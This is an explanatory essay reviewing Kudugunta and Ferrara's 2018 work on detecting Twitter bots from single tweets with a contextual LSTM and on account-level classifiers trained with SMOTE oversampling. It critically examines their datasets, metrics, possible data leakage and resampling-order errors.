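# Emilio Ferrara and Sneha Kudugunta on Deep Learning for Social Bot Detection

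## Bot detection before 2018 and what the paper set out to change

A social bot is a social media account that software runs, wholly or partly, and that often poses as a person. Many are harmless, such as those that post news headlines or answer companies' customers. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) focuses more on bots that inflate a politician's apparent support, spread malware or make a rumour look popular. It reports that during the 2010 US midterm elections, bots posted thousands of tweets linking to websites with fake news. In another case, bots faked a lively discussion of a technology company called Cynk. Trading algorithms picked up the discussion, and the company's market value rose 200-fold before trading in its shares was suspended.

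In *Deep Neural Networks for Bot Detection* (2018), Sneha Kudugunta and Emilio Ferrara proposed a way to judge from a single tweet whether its author is a bot. The paper came out as a preprint in February and in the journal *Information Sciences* that October. Kudugunta was at the Indian Institute of Technology, Hyderabad. Ferrara was at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and had helped build BotOrNot, the best-known bot detector of the time.

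Researchers wanted such tools both to counter bots and to measure their influence. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) have since challenged those measurements in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. They inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as bots and found no social bots among them.

### BotOrNot and its cost

BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, opened to the public in May 2014. When a user entered the name of a Twitter account, the service used Twitter's application programming interface (API) to retrieve the account's recent tweets and recent tweets that mentioned it. From these it computed more than 1,000 features, or measurements its designers had chosen in advance, and returned a score for how bot-like the account was (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016, *BotOrNot*). *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017)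 gives the count as 1,150 features, drawn from up to 200 tweets and 100 mentions per account.

The features came in six families:

- User features came from the account's metadata, the counts and settings that Twitter supplied apart from the text, such as the number of followers.
- Friends features summarised the accounts it dealt with, for example the median of their follower counts.
- Network features described the pattern of who retweeted and mentioned whom.
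- Temporal features covered the rate of tweeting and the gaps between tweets.
- Content features included how often each part of speech occurred.
- Sentiment features scored emotional tone.

A random forest, a model that pools the verdicts of many decision trees, turned these numbers into the score.

To train the system, Davis and colleagues needed accounts already known to be bots or humans. They got the bots from a group at Texas A&M University, which had set up Twitter accounts that posted gibberish. No human would want to follow such accounts, so their followers were probably bots. Using about 15,000 of these bots and 16,000 human accounts, the team ran a ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the data into ten parts and tested the system on each part after training it on the other nine. It achieved an AUC of 0.95. (AUC is the chance that a random bot scores higher than a random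 human, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) They added that this figure probably overstated the system's performance, because the training data were old.

Varol and colleagues drew 3,000 recently active accounts, labelled them by hand with the help of four volunteers, and used them to test the model trained on older bots. The AUC fell to 0.85. Retraining on both collections raised it to 0.94, but the test accounts then included the older bots, which were easier to detect. A model trained and tested on the new accounts alone reached 0.89. The choice of training data also changed the estimated share of bots on Twitter. Among some 14 million active English-language accounts, the estimate was 9% with models trained on the older bots and up to 15% with models trained on the hand-labelled accounts.

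BotOrNot was also hard to use on large numbers of accounts, because it had to query Twitter about each one and Twitter limited queries. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, put the limit at 43,200 accounts a day for each API key. A program that requested only profile data could process 8.6 million.

Ferrara had run into this limit before the work with Kudugunta. *Disinformation and Social Bot Operations* (Ferrara, 2017) examined MacronLeaks, a Twitter campaign to spread leaked documents just before the French presidential election. The data covered 2,068,728 users. At 43,200 a day, scoring them all with one key would have taken about 48 days. Twitter also returned nothing about suspended or deleted accounts, and many of the MacronLeaks bots disappeared soon after the vote. Ferrara therefore trained a much simpler model,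 a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The inputs were ten profile fields that Twitter had already delivered with the tweets. In cross-validation, the model reached 92% accuracy and an AUC of 0.89.

Earlier work had hinted that so little information could be enough. Varol and colleagues had found that user metadata alone gave an AUC above 0.9, and that the ten best features did about as well. Much of BotOrNot's demanding data collection therefore seemed to improve detection only slightly.

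### The case for single tweets

Kudugunta and Ferrara asked whether a classifier could accurately predict if a bot or a human posted a given tweet, and whether researchers could get more labelled examples from an existing dataset without the expense of collecting and annotating new accounts. They addressed the first question with a contextual LSTM, a neural network that combines a tweet's text with its metadata, and the second with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones.

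The main argument for using single tweets is that they provide many more training examples than accounts do. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with several layers, benefits from very large numbers of labelled examples, and labelled accounts are scarce. The dataset that Kudugunta and Ferrara used had 8,386 labelled accounts, which had posted 11,834,866 tweets. Giving each tweet its author's label increases the number of examples about 1,400-fold without further manual labelling.

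Tweet-level detection also does not need the account's history. A tweet's text and metadata arrive together, so the classifier does not have to query Twitter again. Kudugunta and Ferrara thought this method could be used to catch accounts that mix automated and human-written tweets, and to flag individual suspicious tweets in feeds that contain both genuine and automated posts.

However, the 1,400-fold gain in examples is less useful than it looks. Nobody labeled the tweets individually, so a song lyric posted by a bot counts as a bot tweet, even though a person might have posted the same words. The examples also aren't independent, because all 11.8 million come from the same 8,386 accounts, and every bot among them belonged to one of three campaigns.

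### Three bot campaigns

The data came from *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017), and later researchers call the collection cresci-2017. Kudugunta and Ferrara used the genuine accounts and the three groups that Cresci and colleagues call social spambots, which closely imitate ordinary users. They left out the older kinds of spam account and the fake followers bought online.

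| Group | Accounts | Tweets | Tweets per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine accounts | 3,474 | 8,377,522 | 2,411 |
| Rome election bots | 991 | 1,610,176 | 1,625 |
| Talnts bots | 3,457 | 428,542 | 124 |
| Amazon bots | 464 | 1,418,626 | 3,057 |
| All bots | 4,912 | 3,457,344 | 704 |

The Rome bots promoted a candidate in the city's 2014 mayoral election who had hired a social media marketing firm. Their profiles had stolen photographs and invented biographies, and they had thousands of followers, most of them genuine users. They posted a few quotations, songs and YouTube videos on an ordinary day, but whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted the post within minutes. Some human users tried to start conversations with them.

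The second group promoted Talnts, a phone app for hiring artists. Most of its tweets were harmless chatter, with an occasional message urging a particular user to buy the paid version. The third group advertised products on Amazon and also hid its links among harmless tweets.

To find human accounts, Cresci and colleagues sent a simple question to random Twitter users, checked the replies by hand, and kept the 3,474 accounts that answered. For the bots, they collected every account that had behaved suspiciously in each campaign and compared the accounts with one another, looking for similar timelines. Bots made up 50.05% of the candidate's retweeters, 94.5% of the accounts that had tweeted the Talnts hashtag, and 89.29% of those that had posted the suspicious Amazon links. *Social Fingerprinting* (2017), which uses two groups of social spambots, describes the annotators as two postgraduate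 students with experience of Twitter.

Comparing accounts mattered because people who judged them one at a time missed most social spambots. Cresci and colleagues paid workers on CrowdFlower, a site for small online jobs, to sort 4,428 accounts into bots and genuine users. Three workers judged each account, and the majority decided. The 247 workers whose answers counted had first shown they could recognise easy cases. They identified 91% of traditional spambots and 92% of genuine accounts, but only 328 of 1,393 social spambots, or 24%. Twitter did no better with the social spambots, having suspended 4.6% of the Rome bots, 3.8% of the Talnts bots and none of the Amazon bots, though it had caught 73.5% of the purchased fake followers.

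### Measures and trivial baselines

How well did earlier detectors do on these bots? The answer depends heavily on the measure. Take 100 accounts, of which 25 are bots, and a detector that produces these results:

| | Detector answers "bot" | Detector answers "human" |
|---|---|---|
| 25 bots | 5 | 20 |
| 75 humans | 6 | 69 |

Accuracy is the share of all accounts that the detector labels correctly, here 74% (5 bots and 69 humans out of 100 accounts). Precision is the share of accounts labeled as bots that are bots, here 45% (5 of 11). Recall is the share of bots that the detector finds, here 20% (5 of 25). A detector that labeled every account human would find no bots, but its accuracy would be 75%, one point higher.

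On the Rome bots, Cresci and colleagues measured BotOrNot's accuracy at 0.734, its precision at 0.471 and its recall at 0.208, which means it missed about four-fifths of the bots in that campaign. (They describe the test set as half bots and half genuine accounts, but the three figures are consistent only if about a quarter of the scored accounts were bots.) On the Amazon bots, the same tool had a recall of 0.950 and a precision of 0.635.

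Cresci and colleagues rebuilt and tested a second feature-based classifier, which found 17% of the Rome bots and 41% of the Amazon bots. Comparing accounts in bulk worked better. Their own method writes each account's actions as a string of letters, like DNA, and looks for long stretches that many accounts share. Its accuracy was 0.976 on the Rome test and 0.929 on the Amazon test. Such a method has some advantage on data labeled by spotting similar timelines. Still, they concluded that detection should move from single accounts to groups. Kudugunta and Ferrara used the same bots but went in the opposite direction, from accounts to individual tweets.

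AUC is calculated from accounts' scores, before anyone picks a threshold above which an account counts as a bot. Suppose two bots score 0.9 and 0.4, and three humans score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first bot outscores all three humans and the second outscores two, so the bot has the higher score in five of the six possible bot-human pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. The name stands for area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of bots caught against the share of humans wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. Measuring that area gives the same number as counting pairs. Giving every account the same score gives an AUC of 0.5, however many bots the data contain.

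Accuracy has no such fixed baseline, and on this dataset the baseline depends on the task. Bots make up 58.6% of the accounts, so labeling every account a bot is right 58.6% of the time. But the Talnts bots, seven in ten of the bot accounts, hardly tweeted, and humans wrote most of the tweets. Labeling every tweet as human is therefore right 70.8% of the time, and a tweet classifier with 80% accuracy would improve on that by only about nine points.

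## How the contextual LSTM classifies a single tweet

The contextual LSTM converts the words of a tweet into 32 numbers, adds six counts from the tweet's metadata, and uses all 38 numbers to calculate a score for whether a bot posted the tweet. This invented tweet, which ends with a link, will serve as an example: "@marta_r AMAZING headphones sooo cheap only 20 left #deals".

### Turning words into numbers

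Kudugunta and Ferrara first replaced every user mention, link, hashtag and number with a tag that gives only its type. They did the same with common emojis, using five tags such as "smile" and "heart". They then put all words in lower case, and added a tag after any word that had been in capitals or had a letter repeated more than twice. With the tags shown in capitals, the invented tweet becomes:

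USER amazing ALLCAPS headphones so ELONGATED cheap only NUMBER left HASHTAG URL

The tags prevent the network from learning particular usernames or web addresses. A link to an Amazon product and a link to a news story become the same tag.

Kudugunta and Ferrara's treatment of hashtags is less clear. They wrote that they followed the method of GloVe's creators, but the script for that method, *preprocess-twitter.rb* by Romain Paulus and Jeffrey Pennington, keeps the words of a hashtag, turning "#deals" into a tag followed by "deals". If the app's name in the Talnts hashtag stayed in the text and had its own vector, the network could have used it to identify some of that campaign's tweets.

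Next, GloVe supplies a vector, or list of numbers, for each word and tag. Stanford NLP's *GloVe* page offers vectors trained on 2 billion tweets, in lengths of 25, 50, 100 and 200 numbers. The training starts with a table of how often words occur near one another. It then adjusts the vectors until multiplying two of them entry by entry and adding the results gives roughly the logarithm of the probability that the two words occur together. Words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so the nearest neighbours of "frog" include "frogs" and "toad".

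These vectors come from unlabelled tweets, so the network starts with some information about words that are rare in the labelled data. What it learns from tweets containing "cheap" can also apply to tweets with words that people use in similar ways. If each vector has 50 numbers, the 12 words and tags in the example become 600 numbers.

### Reading the tweet in order

The LSTM processes the words one at a time. It has 32 memory cells, each holding one number, and each cell has three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, the forget gate controls how much of the old memory stays, the input gate controls how much new information enters, and the output gate controls how much the memory affects the cell's output. For a single cell, the calculation at each word is:

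new memory = (forget gate × old memory) + (input gate × new information)

output = output gate × tanh(new memory)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Suppose a cell holds 0.5 when the LSTM reaches the word "cheap". If the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate 0.8 and the new information 0.7, the new memory is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.01. With an output gate of 0.5, the cell's output is 0.5 × tanh(1.01), or about 0.38.

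To calculate a gate, the LSTM takes a weighted sum of the current word's vector and all 32 outputs from the previous word, adds a constant, and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. It calculates the new information in the same way, but uses tanh for the last step. Each gate has its own weights, which training adjusts. After training, a cell could store the fact that a tweet opened with a mention and keep it until a link appears at the end.

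Kudugunta and Ferrara do not specify which version of the LSTM they used, but the choice probably made little difference. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard design with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, in 5,400 experimental runs. None of the variants was significantly better, and the forget gate and the final tanh were the most important parts.

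After the last word, the cells' 32 outputs summarize the tweet. The memory then resets, so nothing carries over to the next tweet, even if the same account wrote it. The network therefore cannot use repetition or timing, such as the Rome bots' near-simultaneous retweets.

### Adding the metadata

The six counts are the tweet's retweets, replies, favourites (now called likes), hashtags, links and mentions. Kudugunta and Ferrara attached them to the end of the LSTM's summary. Feeding them to the LSTM as if they were words would make little sense, because they have no order. If the invented tweet has two favourites and no retweets or replies, the added numbers are 0, 0, 2, 1, 1 and 1.

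The resulting 38 numbers pass through a layer of 128 units and then one of 64. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces any negative result with zero. These layers let the network use combinations of features, so a link might count as stronger evidence of a bot in a tweet with sales language than in one about the news. A final step turns the 64 results into a single score.

All six counts describe the tweet, although the paper's abstract refers to "user metadata". The network does not use the account's follower count or any other profile field.

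The counts of hashtags, links and mentions add little new information because these already appear in the text as tags, although exact totals may save the LSTM from having to count them. The counts of retweets, replies and favourites do add information, but they grow only after posting. A detector that checked tweets as they appeared would receive zeros for all three, whoever wrote the tweets, while the network was trained on tweets that had had time to collect responses. Kudugunta and Ferrara did not test how much accuracy such a detector would lose.

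### Training with two outputs

During training, the network also makes a second prediction, called the auxiliary output, from the LSTM's 32 numbers alone. Both predictions have the same target, the bot or human label. The loss, which measures how wrong the network is and which training tries to reduce, combines the two:

total loss = 0.8 × main loss + 0.2 × auxiliary loss

Suppose a bot posted the invented tweet, and the main output gives a 90% probability of a bot and the auxiliary output 60%. A common loss for such tasks is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The main loss is then 0.11, the auxiliary loss 0.51 and the weighted total about 0.19. The auxiliary output contributes more than half of the total despite its smaller weight, so improving the text summary can still reduce the total substantially.

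Kudugunta and Ferrara added the auxiliary output to regularise the network, or stop it from fitting quirks of its training data. They took the idea from *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), which describes an image-recognition network with extra classifiers attached to its middle layers. Its designers hoped these classifiers would regularise the network and strengthen the training signal reaching its early layers. They gave the classifiers a weight of 0.3 and discarded them after training.

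*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) later found that adding an extra classifier to an image network made little difference for most of the training but left the network slightly more accurate at the end. Kudugunta and Ferrara don't report results for the contextual LSTM without its auxiliary output, so it isn't known whether that output helped.

The overall design uses standard parts and closely resembles an example in the manual for Keras, a software library for building neural networks. The example predicts how many retweets and likes a news headline will get. It too has an LSTM with 32 outputs, extra data joined to those outputs, and an auxiliary prediction with a weight of 0.2. Kudugunta and Ferrara believed they were the first to use such a network to classify social media accounts.

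### How much the text and the metadata contribute

The table compares the main tweet-level results with a baseline that labels every tweet as human. The metadata-only row shows the best result from four conventional classifiers.

| System | Accuracy | AUC | Errors per 1,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tweet called human | 70.8% | 0.5 | 292 |
| Metadata only (random forest) | 80.42% | 0.7765 | 196 |
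| Text only, 50-number vectors | 95.53% | 0.9567 | 45 |
| Contextual LSTM, 25-number vectors | 95.67% | 0.9585 | 43 |
| Contextual LSTM, 50-number vectors | 96.18% | 0.9627 | 38 |
| Contextual LSTM, 100-number vectors | 96.18% | 0.9626 | 38 |
| Contextual LSTM, 200-number vectors | 96.33% | 0.9643 | 37 |

Text does most of the work. The six counts alone remove about a third of the baseline's errors, and the text alone removes 85%. Adding the counts to the text then prevents only another seven or eight errors per 1,000 tweets. (Resampling the training data raised the metadata-only accuracy to about 92%, which is still below the text-only LSTM.)

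Kudugunta and Ferrara conclude that metadata "decreases the error rate by nearly 20%". The figure appears to come from comparing the text-only LSTM, which has an error rate of 4.47%, with the best contextual LSTM, at 3.67%, a cut of 17.9%. But that contextual LSTM also had word vectors four times as long. When both networks use 50-number vectors, the error rate falls from 4.47% to 3.82%, a cut of 14.5%. Even this figure is uncertain, because Kudugunta and Ferrara give one result for each network, and retraining a network from a different random start usually gives a slightly different result.

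Kudugunta and Ferrara may have calculated AUC from the classifiers' final bot-or-human answers. AUC normally depends on the scores alone, so it need not equal accuracy. But in one set of tests, where resampling had made bots and humans about equally common, the two agreed to within 0.0001 for all four metadata classifiers. Calculating AUC from the final answers would explain this, because it would then be the average of the share of bot tweets and the share of human tweets classified correctly, which equals accuracy when there are equal numbers of each.

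If so, and if the test tweets had the same mix of bots and humans as the whole dataset, the published figures imply that the best contextual LSTM correctly classified about 96.7% of bot tweets and 96.2% of human tweets, compared with about 71% and 84% for the metadata-only random forest. An AUC calculated from the LSTM's scores would probably have been higher than 0.9643.

### What the hidden units reveal

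Kudugunta and Ferrara also plotted the LSTM's 32 outputs after each word of one human tweet and one bot tweet, and found clear differences. They suggested that the units might correspond to different linguistic features. However, any two tweets with different words will produce different outputs. Comparing two human tweets would have shown how much of the difference had to do with bots.

A second, more informative pair of plots shows the distribution of each unit's final output across many tweets, separately for bots and humans. The first unit's output stayed close to 0 for human tweets but varied widely around −0.6 for bot tweets. The last unit's output also stayed near 0 for humans but ranged from −1 to 0 for bots. Most of the 32 units showed a similarly marked difference between bots and humans.

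These plots confirm that the LSTM's summary separates the two groups, as its accuracy already implied, but they don't show which words or patterns are responsible. A unit that reacts to bot tweets might be responding to sales language, to the tag for a link, or to Italian, because of the Rome campaign. Researchers could find out by collecting the tweets that produce a unit's most extreme values, or by changing one word at a time and checking how the score moves. In the invented tweet, they might remove the link or replace "cheap" with "lovely".

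Kudugunta and Ferrara said they used so few metadata features partly for interpretability. A retweet count is easy to understand, but most of the network's accuracy comes from the text, which reaches the final layers as 32 numbers with no known meaning.

### Which tweets the network was tested on

A classifier should be tested on examples that were not in its training data. Kudugunta and Ferrara do not explain in the preprint how they divided the tweets, and they mention releasing their code only as a future plan. The obvious method would be to pick test tweets at random. If they set aside 20% this way, an average bot from the Talnts campaign, with 124 tweets, would have about 99 in the training set and 25 in the test set. Almost every account in the test set would then also be in the training set.

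This could inflate the score, because people and bots both repeat patterns in their tweets. If an account often posts the same slogan, or always puts its hashtag before its link, the network can learn to associate that pattern with the label "bot". It will then classify the account's other tweets correctly without having learned anything about bots in general.

Arango, Pérez and Poblete, in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), showed how large the effect can be. They re-ran two LSTM-based systems for finding hateful tweets and reproduced the published scores of 93% and 94% on F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. After they corrected other mistakes in how the systems had used the test data, the scores fell to 73% and 80%. When they also made sure that no user had tweets in both the training and the test set, the scores fell to 44% and 35%.

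The contextual LSTM was probably affected less. Two users wrote 65% of the hateful tweets in that dataset, whereas Kudugunta and Ferrara's bot tweets came from 4,912 accounts. When Arango and colleagues limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from other people, the two systems scored 78% and 76% with no shared users. The contextual LSTM is also too small to memorise most of 11.8 million tweets. Going by its layer sizes, the largest version has about 43,000 adjustable weights apart from the word vectors.

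Shared text may be a bigger problem than shared authors. Each time the Rome candidate tweeted, up to 991 bots retweeted the same words. A random split would put most of the copies in the training set and the rest in the test set, so the network would be tested on text it had already been trained on with the correct label. Keeping each account's tweets in a single set would not solve this, because different bots posted the copies. A stricter test would remove duplicates, or train on two of the campaigns and test on the third.

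### False alarms when bots are rare

Even if the accuracy is right, the share of flagged tweets that come from bots depends on how common bot tweets are. The table shows the results for 10,000 tweets if a detector correctly classifies 96% of bot tweets and 96% of human tweets, close to the rates estimated above.

| Share of tweets from bots | Bot tweets flagged | Human tweets flagged | Flags that are right |
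|---|---|---|---|
| 29.2%, as in the dataset | 2,803 | 283 | 91% |
| 10% | 960 | 360 | 73% |
| 1% | 96 | 396 | 20% |

If 1% of 10,000 tweets come from bots, there are 100 bot tweets and 9,900 human tweets. The detector finds 96 of the bot tweets but also wrongly flags 4% of the human tweets, or 396, so about four out of five flags are wrong.

The precision of 0.96 that Kudugunta and Ferrara report for the contextual LSTM is probably an average over both classes, weighted by class size. Such an average would make recall equal accuracy, as it does for every system in their tweet-level results. Precision for bot tweets alone would then be about 0.91, so the reported figure need not conflict with the first row.

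False alarms also make it harder to use flagged tweets to find accounts that mix automated and human posts. The average human account in the dataset had 2,411 tweets. At an error rate of 4%, about 96 of them would be flagged, so a handful of flags is weak evidence that an account is partly automated. A high proportion of flagged tweets would be better evidence, but the errors may not be spread evenly across accounts. A person who often posts links to products could have many tweets flagged because of those links.

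## Synthetic oversampling and the account-level classifiers

Kudugunta and Ferrara also trained classifiers to judge whole accounts. These ignore the text of tweets and use ten fields from the account's profile. Five are counts:

- tweets posted
- followers
- friends, meaning the accounts that the user follows
- favourites, meaning the tweets that the user has liked
- lists that include the account

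The other five are yes/no fields:

- whether the profile still has Twitter's default design
- whether the user allows location data on tweets
- whether the profile uses a background image
- whether Twitter has verified the account
- whether the account is protected, so that only approved followers can read it

They trained five standard classifiers on these fields, first with the original accounts and then with a resampled set made by adding artificial accounts and deleting awkward ones.

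### How SMOTE creates an account

When one class is rare, a classifier can score well while mostly ignoring it. Copying the rare examples is a simple remedy, but Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, found that it led decision trees to draw small, overly specific regions around the copied points. Their alternative, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new points between existing ones:

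1. Choose an example x from the rarer class.
2. Find its nearest neighbours within that class (they used five) and pick one at random.
3. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1 and create the point x_new = x + λ(x_neighbour − x).

Suppose x is an account with 100 followers and 1,000 tweets, and its neighbour has 200 followers and 3,000 tweets. The differences are 100 and 2,000. If λ is 0.25, the new account has 100 + 0.25 × 100 = 125 followers and 1,000 + 0.25 × 2,000 = 1,500 tweets. It gets the same label as x and its neighbour.

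Oversampling can give yes/no fields values that no real account can have. If "verified" is 0 for one parent and 1 for the other, the same λ gives the new account a value of 0.25 or 0.75. Chawla and colleagues therefore proposed a variant that gives such a field the most common value among the neighbours. Kudugunta and Ferrara mention only the basic method, although half of their fields are yes/no. Unless the software rounds them, fractional values reveal that an account is artificial and also reveal its label, because all artificial accounts belong to the same class.

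The choice of neighbours depends on the scale of each field. The two accounts above are about 2,002 units apart, almost entirely because of their tweet counts. A difference in "verified" would barely change that distance. Researchers often rescale the fields to prevent this, but Kudugunta and Ferrara say only that their features needed little or no preprocessing.

### Deleting awkward examples

SMOTE ignores any accounts that lie between the two parents. If two human accounts sit on opposite sides of a cluster of bots, the artificial human account may land among the bots. Kudugunta and Ferrara therefore followed SMOTE with one of two cleaning methods.

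Edited nearest neighbours (ENN) deletes examples whose labels differ from those of nearby examples. The original version, which *UBL* (2016) describes, deletes an example if at least two of its three nearest neighbours have a different label. Kudugunta and Ferrara call the combination of SMOTE and ENN "SMOTENN".

A Tomek link is a pair of examples that have different labels and are each other's nearest neighbours. The cleaning step deletes either both examples or only the one from the larger class. It usually removes far fewer examples than ENN. *Survey of resampling techniques for improving classification performance in unbalanced datasets* (2016) demonstrates both methods on a dataset whose larger class had 6,320 examples. ENN with five neighbours deleted 1,200 of them, and Tomek-link cleaning deleted 269.

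### Results on accounts

The table gives the accuracy of each account-level classifier. The SGD classifier is a simple model trained on a few examples at a time. AdaBoost builds a series of simple models, each trained with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their predictions.

| Classifier | No resampling | SMOTE + ENN | SMOTE + Tomek links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.66% | 98.59% | 90.94% |
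| SGD classifier | 87.26% | 94.33% | 90.30% |
| Random forest | 98.39% | 99.37% | 98.59% |
| AdaBoost | 98.23% | 99.81% | 98.65% |
| Two-layer neural network | 94.96% | 98.78% | 93.91% |

Without resampling, a random forest using ten profile fields correctly classified 98.39% of the accounts in this dataset, compared with 58.6% for labelling every account a bot. Resampling with SMOTENN reduced AdaBoost's errors from about 18 per 1,000 accounts to 2.

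Kudugunta and Ferrara took this as evidence that synthetic oversampling is very effective. But both combinations include SMOTE, and the one with Tomek links helped much less. It raised AdaBoost's accuracy by 0.42 points and logistic regression's by 0.28. The neural network's accuracy fell by about a point, though that network also had a smaller first layer than the one trained without resampling. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from ENN, which deletes examples and creates none. Kudugunta and Ferrara do not report results for SMOTE alone or ENN alone, which would have shown this directly.

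### Where the abstract and the results differ

In the abstract, Kudugunta and Ferrara describe a contextual LSTM, then write that they applied "the same architecture" to accounts and achieved an AUC above 99%. In their results, however, AdaBoost achieved the highest AUC, 0.9981, followed by the random forest with 0.9938. The only neural network they tested on accounts had no LSTM, and its AUC never exceeded 0.9879.

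The abstract also presents SMOTE as a way to turn roughly 3,000 examples of sophisticated bots into a dataset large enough to train deep networks. But the original data has fewer humans (3,474) than bots (4,912), so balancing the classes in the usual way would create 1,438 artificial human accounts and no artificial bots. The dataset would grow by only 17%, to 9,824 accounts, and the cleaning step would then remove some of them. Kudugunta and Ferrara also trained the contextual LSTM without any oversampled metadata.

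### Results on tweet metadata

Among tweets the position is reversed: humans wrote most of them, so SMOTE would create artificial bot tweets. Kudugunta and Ferrara tried the same resampling on four classifiers that used only the six tweet counts. These were the accuracies:

| Classifier | No resampling | SMOTE + ENN | SMOTE + Tomek links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.08% | 91.88% | 76.66% |
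| SGD classifier | 76.25% | 89.92% | 76.64% |
| Random forest | 80.42% | 92.33% | 77.47% |
| AdaBoost | 79.91% | 92.34% | 77.15% |

Again, the improvement came from ENN. Kudugunta and Ferrara said the reasons were not apparent and needed further investigation. They hypothesised that bot tweets have identical or very similar metadata, which suits a nearest-neighbour method.

That could explain why ENN removes human tweets that lie among bot tweets in the training data, but not why the classifier should then do better on new tweets. Human tweets with the same counts would still appear in the test set, and the classifier would now be more likely to classify them as bot tweets.

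Using only six counts also limits a classifier's accuracy, because it has to give the same answer for every tweet with the same counts. Suppose 100 test tweets each have one link and zeros for everything else, and humans wrote 70 of them. The best possible answer is "human", which is right 70% of the time, and no change to the training data can improve on that. If Kudugunta and Ferrara trained on most of their 11.8 million tweets, the random forest should already have been close to the limit for the common combinations of counts. A further gain of 12 points on the same test tweets would be surprising.

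Cleaning the test tweets, however, could easily produce such a gain. All 100 tweets in the example are equally close to one another, so suppose ENN in effect picks each tweet's three neighbours at random from the group. The chance that at least two of them are human is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. ENN would then keep about 55 of the 70 human tweets but only about 6 of the 30 bot tweets. The answer "human" would then be right about 90% of the time, although the classifier had learned nothing new.

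### Resampling before or after the split

Researchers should set the test data aside first and resample only the training data. If they resample everything before splitting it, ENN removes hard cases from the test set, and an artificial example in the training set may lie very close to a real test example that SMOTE used to create it.

Kudugunta and Ferrara do not state in the preprint whether they resampled the data before or after splitting it. Accuracy and AUC are nearly identical in the tweet-level tests with Tomek links, which suggests that bots wrote about half of the test tweets, compared with 29.2% of the dataset. This mix could result from resampling before the split, which would be a mistake, or from deliberately choosing equal numbers of real bot and human tweets for testing.

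On a test set split evenly between bots and humans, labelling every tweet as human would be right only 50% of the time, instead of 70.8%. The fall in AdaBoost's accuracy from 79.91% to 77.15% with Tomek links may therefore reflect a harder test. Its AUC rose slightly, from 0.7618 to 0.7716.

Studies in other fields have measured how much resampling before the train-test split can raise reported accuracy. Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, re-ran a study that had applied SMOTE and ENN before the split to predict heart disease from a survey of about 307,000 people. When they resampled only the training data, the random forest's accuracy fell from 95% to 84%, and logistic regression's from 85% to 68%. Part of that fall may come from the change in the test set's class mix, since only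 about 8% of the people surveyed had heart disease. In *XAI-Driven Intrusion Detection for Internet of Things Networks*, which covers attacks on connected devices, the same mistake raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points.

Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, examined a dataset of 7,043 telephone customers, which is closer in size to the set of Twitter accounts. Using SMOTE before the split inflated the F1 score for customers who had cancelled their contracts by an average of 13.1 points across ten classifiers. Giving the rarer class more weight during training, with the other steps still in the wrong order, caused no such inflation. About 36% of the artificial training examples had at least one parent in the test set. This share is expected if a fifth of the data goes into the test set, because the chance that both parents are in the training set is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

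The effect of SMOTE alone would probably be smaller for the bot accounts, because the two classes are closer in size. Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, compared the two orders on 15 sets of measurements from medical scans. Oversampling first raised AUC by up to 0.34, but by much less where the classes were nearly balanced. In a simulation with random labels, where no classifier can do better than an AUC of 0.5, oversampling first produced values of up to 0.90. Demircioğlu tested SMOTE with Tomek links but not with ENN, which can delete hard cases even when the classes are equal in size.

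Applying SMOTE before the split, which is the wrong order, does not always raise scores. In *Lung cancer risk prediction using interpretable ensemble models*, one combination of classifiers was 93.78% accurate in that order and 95.67% when SMOTE was applied after the split.

AdaBoost's error rate was 1.77% without resampling, or about 148 of the 8,386 accounts, and 0.19% with SMOTENN, or about 16. If ENN had deleted about 130 of the misclassified accounts before testing, AdaBoost would have appeared nearly perfect without improving. Misclassified accounts are likely to be deleted because many of them probably resemble accounts of the other class.

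### Whether SMOTE helps strong classifiers

If Kudugunta and Ferrara did resample only the training data, their gains are unusually large. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, reviewed the evidence and ran their own benchmark. Adding SMOTE to a random forest, or to gradient boosting, another method that combines many trees, made no significant difference to AUC. Adjusting the threshold above which the classifier predicts the rare class gave a better balance between the two classes than SMOTE did. SMOTE also tended to make the predicted probabilities less accurate, because a classifier trained on balanced data learns the wrong proportion of each class.

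Weaker classifiers have more to gain from SMOTE. Intharah and colleagues describe an earlier comparison on 104 datasets in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. Chawla and colleagues also used relatively simple classifiers in 2002, and SMOTE performed best in 44 of their 48 experiments. SMOTE could therefore plausibly help logistic regression, but this evidence gives little reason to expect it to remove nine-tenths of AdaBoost's errors.

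Adding ENN usually doesn't help either when researchers split the data before resampling. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) compared SMOTE with and without ENN, using logistic regression on six datasets. Adding ENN lowered the F1 score on five of them, in one case from 0.219 to zero. On the sixth, it raised the score from 0.423 to 0.877.

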